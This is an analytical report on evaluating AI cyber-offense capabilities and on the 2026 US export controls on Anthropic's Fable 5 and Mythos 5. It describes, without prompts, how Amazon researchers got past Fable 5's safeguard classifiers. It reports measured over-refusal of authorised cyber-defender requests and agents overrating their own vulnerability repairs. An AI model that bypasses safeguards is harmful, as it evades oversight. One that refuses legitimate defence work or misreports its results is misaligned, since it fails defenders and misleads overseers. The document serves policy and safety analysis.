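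Companies have some reason to be vague, because a number only makes sense for a particular test and could be meaningless within months. AISI's ranges went from unsolved to solved within weeks. Still, a company could revise the number whenever it revised the test, and outsiders could then see what had changed.

The Frontier Model Forum also notes that firms have to weigh a model's benefits to defenders. The threshold that Stelling and colleagues quote covers only the attacker, so the company can weigh defenders' interests only afterwards, when it chooses its safeguards.

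### Which stage of an attack gets cheaper?

Even an exact score on a hacking task is hard to act on. A hospital can't work out what to protect first from the fact that a model solved 60% of a set of puzzles. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes measuring how much money, time and skill AI saves an attacker at each stage of an attack.

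One framework divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, preparing malicious code, delivering it, running it, installing software that maintains access, controlling that software remotely, and stealing or destroying whatever the attacker is after. Some stages are bottlenecks because they have traditionally needed a lot of time or expertise. Suppose an attacker spends two days choosing a company, 60 days writing an exploit and three days copying files. A model that could copy the files instantly would shorten the attack by 5%, while one that halved the time needed to write the exploit would shorten it by 46%, so the second model is a bigger threat even though the first performs its task perfectly.

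Their method has four steps:

1. They collected examples of real attacks, including more than 12,000 cases in which someone tried to use AI, and grouped them into seven typical patterns, such as phishing and ransomware. They compare this to the basket of goods that statisticians use to track inflation.
2. They looked for the bottlenecks in each pattern, using data from past break-ins and experts' estimates of what each stage costs.
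3. For each bottleneck they designed or chose tests of how far AI reduces the cost, measured by the time taken, the success rate, the skill required and the number of targets an attacker could handle.
4. They combined the savings into a score for the model.

When they applied this to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, it solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at greater scale. That was a fair description of an early 2025 model, but it is weak evidence about models that can finish Zero Energy. Their criticism of other evaluations has held up better. They said evaluators concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, and few tested reconnaissance, avoiding detection or staying inside a network after breaking in, where models also showed promise.

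The estimates of how difficult each attack stage is are the weak point, and Rodriguez and colleagues concede that they are subjective and depend on the circumstances. The bottleneck also changes over time. Once AI makes exploits easy to produce, the slowest stage of an attack could be choosing among thousands of victims, and a test designed around last year's bottleneck would then measure the wrong stage.

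### From ability to harm

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that evaluators have often stopped after the first of three steps in a risk assessment. Engineers normally identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some information about frequency, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. But adoption also depends on whether the tool saves money, reaches more victims, is easy to use and evades existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and how many people become attackers because of it.

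Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Researchers showed that language models could write persuasive fraudulent emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A separate industry count rose gradually until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, which its compilers attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If losing free addresses hurt phishers that much, writing emails was probably not what limited them. Some fraudsters may want clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people reply to them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also considered attackers who ask a chatbot for technical help. They found that models usually complied and were moderately accurate, and rated the risk as moderate.

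Their argument about method is sound, but the lack of observed harm was always weak evidence about the future. They noted themselves that attackers might just be slow to adopt the technology. By November 2026 adoption was visible. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They combined freely available hacking software, originally written for authorised testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper to run.

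A test of the ability to find unknown flaws would miss this kind of uplift. The uplift also suggests that the frequency half of the assessment needs data from investigations as well as benchmarks. Developers hold some of this data. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) of Anthropic analysed 832 accounts linked to misuse and matched the account holders' actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They concluded that technical sophistication and the range of techniques someone uses, which analysts have traditionally relied on, no longer reliably indicate how dangerous that person is.

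### How large a leap was Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release generally. Anthropic reported that the model had found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Governments held urgent meetings with banks, and within a month the White House was considering rules on the release of new models.

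Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that some security professionals thought the wider reaction to Mythos was overblown. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), early users said that people still had to direct the model and check its work.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), considering exploit building and vulnerability finding separately. For exploit building, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and plotted models by release date. In April, Mythos Preview reached the level that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for November, a lead of about seven months (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the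 trend.

Epoch AI also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, where a large difference in ability produces a small difference in score.

The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations had recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look as well as on their tools, and Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models given the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security startup, said some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had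 publicised, although recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole operating system.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI tools, so their test of Mythos Preview was closer to a fair comparison. The model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools. But curl is a severe test because it is one of the world's most heavily checked programs, and the result would be weak evidence of how the model would perform against a hospital's neglected file server. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers.

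Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits and a less certain one in finding flaws. Its main advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. The two abilities are connected because a model that can write a working exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

### Scoring attack and repair together

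Only one of the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined was explicitly about defence. In that benchmark, from Microsoft, a model reads reports about attackers and writes rules for detecting them. The safety chapter of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers an American open-weight model, has a section headed "Cyber Offense" and none on cyber defence. A few researchers have tested the same models on both attack and defence.

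BountyBench, which Zhang, Ji and colleagues published in 2025, uses 25 real software systems and 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. It has three tasks. In "detect", the agent has to find a flaw without being told what it is. In "exploit", it receives a description of the flaw and has to attack it. In "patch", it receives a description and has to fix the flaw without breaking the program. With up to three attempts at each, OpenAI's Codex agent running the o3 model detected 12.5% of the flaws, exploited 47.5% and patched 90%. Anthropic's Claude Code exploited 57.5% and patched 87.5%.

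These results may overstate the advantage to defenders, because the patching agent did not have to detect the flaw, the task with by far the lowest score. A software maker that doesn't know about a flaw has to detect it before patching it. Zhang and colleagues also counted a patch as successful if it stopped a known exploit, but a real attacker can try another.

Another problem with testing a model on public vulnerabilities is that the flaw, the exploit and the fix may be in the model's training data. To avoid this, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, built five test environments whose flaws had no published solution. Four used flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some that they had reported privately and that were still unpatched. The fifth used a protocol they had altered. Seven AI systems tried to exploit or repair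 each flaw, with three hours per task. Automatic checks scored the results from 0 to 1, and a repair earned credit only if the software still worked.

| Test environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Scores were higher for repair in two environments and for attack in three. Anthropic's Opus 5 averaged 0.600 at attack and 0.217 at repair, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.133 at attack and 0.233 at repair. Kimi K3, which had never reached the top of the ladder on ExploitBench, scored 0.519 at attack, far above GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether open models such as Kimi K3 lag behind closed ones may therefore depend on the test used.

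Heldt and colleagues also tested three older systems on 209 vulnerabilities that were already public. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178, Opus 4.7 exploited 167 and repaired 120, and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175. Only GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, and the gap was small enough to be due to chance. It repaired three fewer vulnerabilities than GPT-5.5 but exploited 40 fewer, so it looked more favorable to defenders mainly because it was worse at attacking. Someone who saw only the difference between a system's two scores could easily overestimate how good it is at repairing vulnerabilities.

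The researchers then checked whether repairs lasted. Another exploit succeeded in 92 (18%) of the 524 test periods in which the original exploit no longer worked. They also let an attacking agent read each repair and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of 117 rounds, but a round also counted as a win for the attacker if the repair broke the program, and the rounds were not independent because the same agents carried on from one to the next. The agents also often overrated their own repairs. In 9 of 12 cases in which an agent reported a complete repair of a nonpublic flaw, the repair scored less than full marks on the checks.

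Heldt and colleagues caution that their five environments are not a representative sample, because they chose software they knew well. They also caution that the attack and repair scores may not be on the same scale. The agents worked alone, so the scores do not measure how much an attacker or a defender would gain from using them. Still, the study shows that a single figure for whether a model favours attack or defence can hide opposite results for different kinds of flaw.

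### A patch protects nobody until someone installs it

All these comparisons stop when the repair passes its tests. The software maker still has to release the patch, and every user has to install it and often restart the machine. The hospital engineer's three unprotected servers already had the patch and needed only a restart. An attacker can use an exploit as soon as it is finished, without waiting for users to install or restart anything.

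Releasing a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose a maker takes 10 days to write a patch, attackers take 20 more to turn it into an exploit, and a hospital needs 30 days after release to install it. The hospital is exposed from day 30 to day 40. Now suppose AI cuts the maker's work and the attackers' work to one day each. The patch comes out on day 1, the exploit exists on day 2, and the hospital installs the patch on day 31, so it is exposed for 29 days instead of 10. The hospital is worse off even though the maker is ten times faster, because installing the patch still takes 30 days.

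This simplified case assumes that nobody attacks before the patch comes out. If attackers were already using the flaw, a faster patch would clearly help. So would finding the flaw before the software went on sale. Some defenders can also skip the wait because they run the systems they fix. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers used models to search the institute's own cloud systems for unsafe settings, which the owner can change directly.

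Software makers are fixing vulnerabilities faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported in early November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But each patch also creates work for the people who run the affected systems, and no benchmark described here measures whether AI helps them keep up.

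Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that AI will help defenders as much as it helps attackers. Martin reports that Chismon cited a maxim from Thomas Dullien, the critic of the Wassenaar definition who is also known as Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical, whereas defenders' problems are political. For example, a hospital can't let an AI agent restart its servers during an operation, so people have to agree on a time. An attacker doesn't need anyone's agreement and can tolerate a tool that sometimes crashes the target.

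After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The hospital in the example above would have almost no exposure if it installed the patch within a day of its release. Whether AI can help ordinary organisations patch that quickly is probably the most important unmeasured part of defender uplift.

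## Why did the United States put export controls on two AI models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon had warned officials that its researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that this would give attackers a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic replied that weaker models could produce everything the bypass had, and the public evidence mostly supports that claim. But officials also doubted that the safeguards would stop a better attempt, and by then they did not trust the company.

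### A promise of voluntary vetting

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI models with advanced cyber abilities. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to develop classified tests of these abilities. The director of the NSA would then decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

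It also directed officials to help defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The tests and the threshold were not due until 1 August, after Anthropic had released its models.

### From release to shutdown

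Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller automated systems called safeguard classifiers blocked requests that looked potentially harmful and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic and the government disagree about how much the government had accepted in advance. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given notice of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic later said it had explicit approval. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new order.

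On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings during a call with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. Amazon's warning may not have been entirely unprompted, because a source told Politico that the government had asked the company for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios, which does not name them.

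Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's side says the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### A rule about foreigners that shut out everyone

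The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Similarly, Netscape gave Americans weak encryption in the 1990s because it could not keep foreigners from downloading the strong version.

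This time the government apparently wanted that result. A US official told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, after realising that the letter would force the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Peter Swire, who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, had already told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, that he suspected officials had used export law because they wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models.

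Export law was quick to use but fitted the case poorly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without the public comments that stopped the bureau's intrusion-software proposal in 2015. This letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but required a licence for foreign nationals from any country. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

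It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might train a rival model on thousands of those answers. But export rules let companies show foreigners in the United States the compiled form of a program, even though an engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

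In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal theory plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled technical information. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law covered it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

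### What the Amazon researchers found

The researchers gave the models code that contained flaws. Fable 5 found several of them, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Nobody disputes these findings, but people disagree about how much this would help an attacker.

Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's least capable models. If these results are right, the reported bypass gave attackers almost no uplift.

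Anthropic had a financial interest in that conclusion, because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public and investors had valued it at $965 billion. But some of its comparisons used competitors' models, so others could check them. Anthropic had also privately sent Amazon's report to an outsider, Katie Moussouris, who had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post for her company, Luta Security, she wrote that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests and turned the output into scripts for testing patches. Defenders find flaws, fix them and check the fixes every day, so in her view removing the model's ability to do this would make it worse at defence.

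Moussouris and the officials may have had the same code in mind. The hospital engineer's program would also look like a successful attack to someone who knew only what it did.

Officials gave a more alarming account. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass is serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. Officials told Fox Business much the same.

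The results from weaker models don't fully resolve this, because officials were worried about what someone might get from Fable 5 next, as well as what Amazon's researchers had already got from it. Even if a bypass produces only harmless output, it still shows a flaw in the safeguard. How serious that flaw is depends on whether separate safeguards protect the model's more dangerous capabilities.

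Anthropic said it had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would usually still be far from anything dangerous. It said the Amazon bypass fell within this margin. It also said that its own staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

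The government says it ran its own tests, but the official who mentioned them to Axios gave no results. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Without the government's results, the only support for the claim that the bypass opened up the whole of Mythos is what officials have said, and everything Moussouris and Anthropic described was much more limited.

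### Why officials did not take Anthropic's word

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had refused because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Relations improved after April, when Anthropic worked with security agencies on access to Mythos Preview, but they soon worsened again.

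Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, to receive Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to a White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls over this, about two weeks before Fable 5 was shut down. Anthropic's side says it withdrew the access promptly and without any threat. The Post also reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

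Semafor reported another possible motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear what evidence the government had for this. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations about the bypass.

Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic. The digital rights group EFF called the controls part of a war on the company, and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated them. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Later events give their denial some support. The administration lifted the controls within three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with it, to limit the release of its next model.

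Officials' explanations suggest that Anthropic's attitude mattered at least as much as the bypass. One official complained to Fox Business about the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix or pause the model. Sacks said Amodei had refused to do either. Anthropic denies refusing a fix and says nobody gave it enough detail to know what to fix. Each side had reason to blame the other, but if a more cooperative reply would have prevented the controls, the measured danger of the bypass was not the only reason for them.

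Amazon's motives are harder to judge. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown, which makes its warning more credible. But it might not have expected the warning to lead to a ban, and it declined to discuss its conversations with the government.

### How far did Anthropic's own warnings prepare the ground?

Newspapers went further than Anthropic's April warning about Mythos Preview. According to Gizmodo, the New York Post ran a headline about "weapons we can't even envision", a phrase from an academic's prediction of what AI might soon develop. Gizmodo also cites a New York Times report that the announcement of Mythos helped end the administration's hands-off policy on AI.

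Two months later, officials used Anthropic's warnings against it. Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering the previous October, now said that it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and could hardly treat a bypass as minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not passed the bar that Mythos set. A test showing that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws therefore did little to change officials' minds. Anthropic was assessing the bypass by what it had produced, but officials were judging Fable 5 by the reputation of its underlying model.

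Anthropic had encouraged this way of thinking. It had told the public that a model of this class was too dangerous without safeguards, and said at Fable 5's launch that safeguards probably could not be made perfect. An official who took both statements seriously had reason to be alarmed by any breach. Anthropic answered that several layers of protection would make a dangerous breach rare and expensive, which is a reasonable argument but a more complicated one. It had no agreed scale for telling officials how serious a jailbreak was, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only afterwards.

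In an essay published that month, Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The directive came with no published assessment and few such protections, so it was not what he had proposed, but his essay made it harder for him to object in principle to officials stopping a release.

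The warnings were probably necessary for the ban but not enough to cause it. They had some basis, since Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits. At first they also led to a policy that favoured defenders. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, the White House originally planned to use the new models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had anything similar. Officials had heard all of Anthropic's warnings by 9 June and did not stop the release. The bypass and the argument over how to respond to it came later.

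### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without a deal. The official who spoke to Axios said that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, and that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rejected its first changes as inadequate. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but did not block the reported technique.

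On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also exempted those organisations' foreign employees. They could therefore use Mythos 5, the model with the fewest safeguards, while the American public still could not use Fable 5.

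The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help test them.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse.
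- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Much of this resembles the voluntary scheme in the 2 June order, except that Anthropic agreed to it after the government had shown it could switch off Anthropic's best products. One person familiar with the dispute had called the directive "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI also soon limited the first release of GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, to customers the government had approved, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

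### The open letter

Two days after the shutdown, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published a letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures that evening, and SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Moussouris, senior people at Sophos, Zoom and Adobe, and a former NSA official responsible for AI.

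The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They said the bypass only allowed secure code review, which they did not regard as an attack capability. They added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and a Chinese open model could do the same. They wanted any future restrictions to follow scientific evidence and an open process.

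The number of signatories shows how widely security professionals objected, but it adds little evidence about the bypass, because most of them had not read Amazon's report. Moussouris thought their willingness to sign anyway showed how much they needed the models. Many also worked for security companies, which benefit from having the best tools.

The letter also said the government had taken "the best models away from defenders". Zack Korman, the cofounder of an AI security company, complained that the letter's statements contradicted each other. He had a point, because if other models do the job equally well, defenders who lose Fable 5 can switch as easily as attackers can. The signatories could answer that Fable 5 was ordinary at the tasks in Amazon's report but better at other work, such as writing and repairing large programs. Stamos drew a similar distinction in Axios' *Cyber leaders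 defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept but only the Mythos models could turn them into complete, autonomous attacks.

### What did defenders lose in 18 days?

It depends on which model they used.

| Model | Who had it before 12 June | What happened during the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public, for three days | Unavailable until 1 July |
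| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Unavailable until Commerce cleared more than 100 American organisations on 26 June |
| Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations | Some kept it, including Cisco and Dragos |
| Opus 4.8 and other older Claude models | The public | Still available |

Defenders who used Fable 5 for explicit security work probably lost the least, because its classifiers had already been sending much of that work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Those who used it for ordinary programming lost more, since the classifiers interfered less there, but they had had only three days to start relying on it.

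The best-known evidence of what defenders stood to lose comes from Mythos Preview, which the letter of 12 June did not name. Stokel-Walker cites Mozilla, which fixed 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified, and Cloudflare, which used a Mythos model to check whether flaws in its own systems were exploitable. These cases show how useful such models can be, but both companies had done the work before the letter arrived.

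Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws with Mythos Preview in about eight weeks, or roughly 180 a day. Not all of them stopped, but if they had done so for 18 days, they would have found about 3,200 fewer flaws by the end of the month. A partner that lost access could have found most of the same flaws in July. The delay would have mattered if attackers had found one of them first, but none of the critics named a break-in that happened this way.

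The loss was clearer for defenders outside the United States. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing, but The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reports that the agency then learned it would not get access. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating over its international partners, so some of them waited longer than 18 days. The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals had been using Fable 5, but gave no example of work that the shutdown had interrupted.

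The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. According to Lawfare, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about relying on American models, and a Japanese laboratory advertised a new model as free from the risk of export controls. These statements show that people were worried, but they don't show that anyone changed suppliers or became less secure.

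There is little evidence that attackers lost anything. Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm, and attackers could still use the other models that had matched it in the tests. The controls would have stopped anyone about to find a much wider bypass, but nobody has produced evidence that such a person existed.

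## What do AI safeguards against attackers cost defenders?

Fable 5 came back after the June directive with a stricter safeguard classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris replied that such work is the daily work of defence. The government had lifted its controls, but in her view they were still slowing defenders down through the safeguards.

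### Why a classifier stops both sides

A safeguard classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the company blocks requests that score above a cut-off it chooses. The classifier has little information beyond the text of the conversation, and the hospital engineer's request for her test program would look much like a thief's. If the two requests are identical, any cut-off will either block both or allow both.

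OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a real flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, the ordinary GPT-5.5 either stopped with a warning about cybersecurity risk or declined to write it and offered other help, such as a version scanner. The same model, set up for vetted defenders, wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. A version scanner is a poor substitute, since at the hospital it could have reported all forty servers as patched, including the three that still needed a restart.

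Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers are meant to stop clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets the cut-off for blocking lower still, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic argued in June that the margin also limits what a minor jailbreak can reach. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely.

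Anthropic introduced its real-time classifiers in April 2026, when it released Opus 4.7. AppSec Santa (2026), an application security website, describes an early false positive. Its author asked Claude Code about a worm targeting Claude Code, and a classifier blocked the question.

### A million requests

When attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a model receives a million security requests, of which one in a thousand is malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones.

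| | Requests | Blocked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The classifier can be worth using even though it blocks about 50 legitimate requests for every harmful one. Suppose each harmful request belongs to a separate attack, and an answer would raise the attacker's chance of breaking in from 2% to 6%. Blocking 990 of them prevents about 40 break-ins. If each wrongly blocked request takes five minutes of a defender's time, defenders lose about 4,160 hours. At $100 an hour, that comes to roughly $10,500 for each break-in prevented, which is worthwhile if the average break-in costs more than that.

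If the attackers can switch to another model that gives them a 5% chance of breaking in, blocking the same 990 requests prevents only about 10 break-ins, at a cost of $42,000 each. If the other model is as good as the first, the classifier prevents no break-ins, and defenders still lose the same 4,160 hours. The classifier blocks 990 requests in all three cases, so the number of harmful requests a company blocks is a poor measure of how much harm it has prevented.

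Defenders can switch models too, which would reduce their losses, but they have to follow rules that criminals don't. An employee can often use only the models that the employer has approved, and a hospital can't send its records to whichever service will accept them. Five minutes is also only an average. A block during routine work may cause no delay, while one during a break-in could cause hours of delay.

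### How often do models refuse defenders?

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured false positives using prompts from a real contest. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, took 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from an authorised defender, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 291 times, or 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The rate also depended heavily on the task:

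| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

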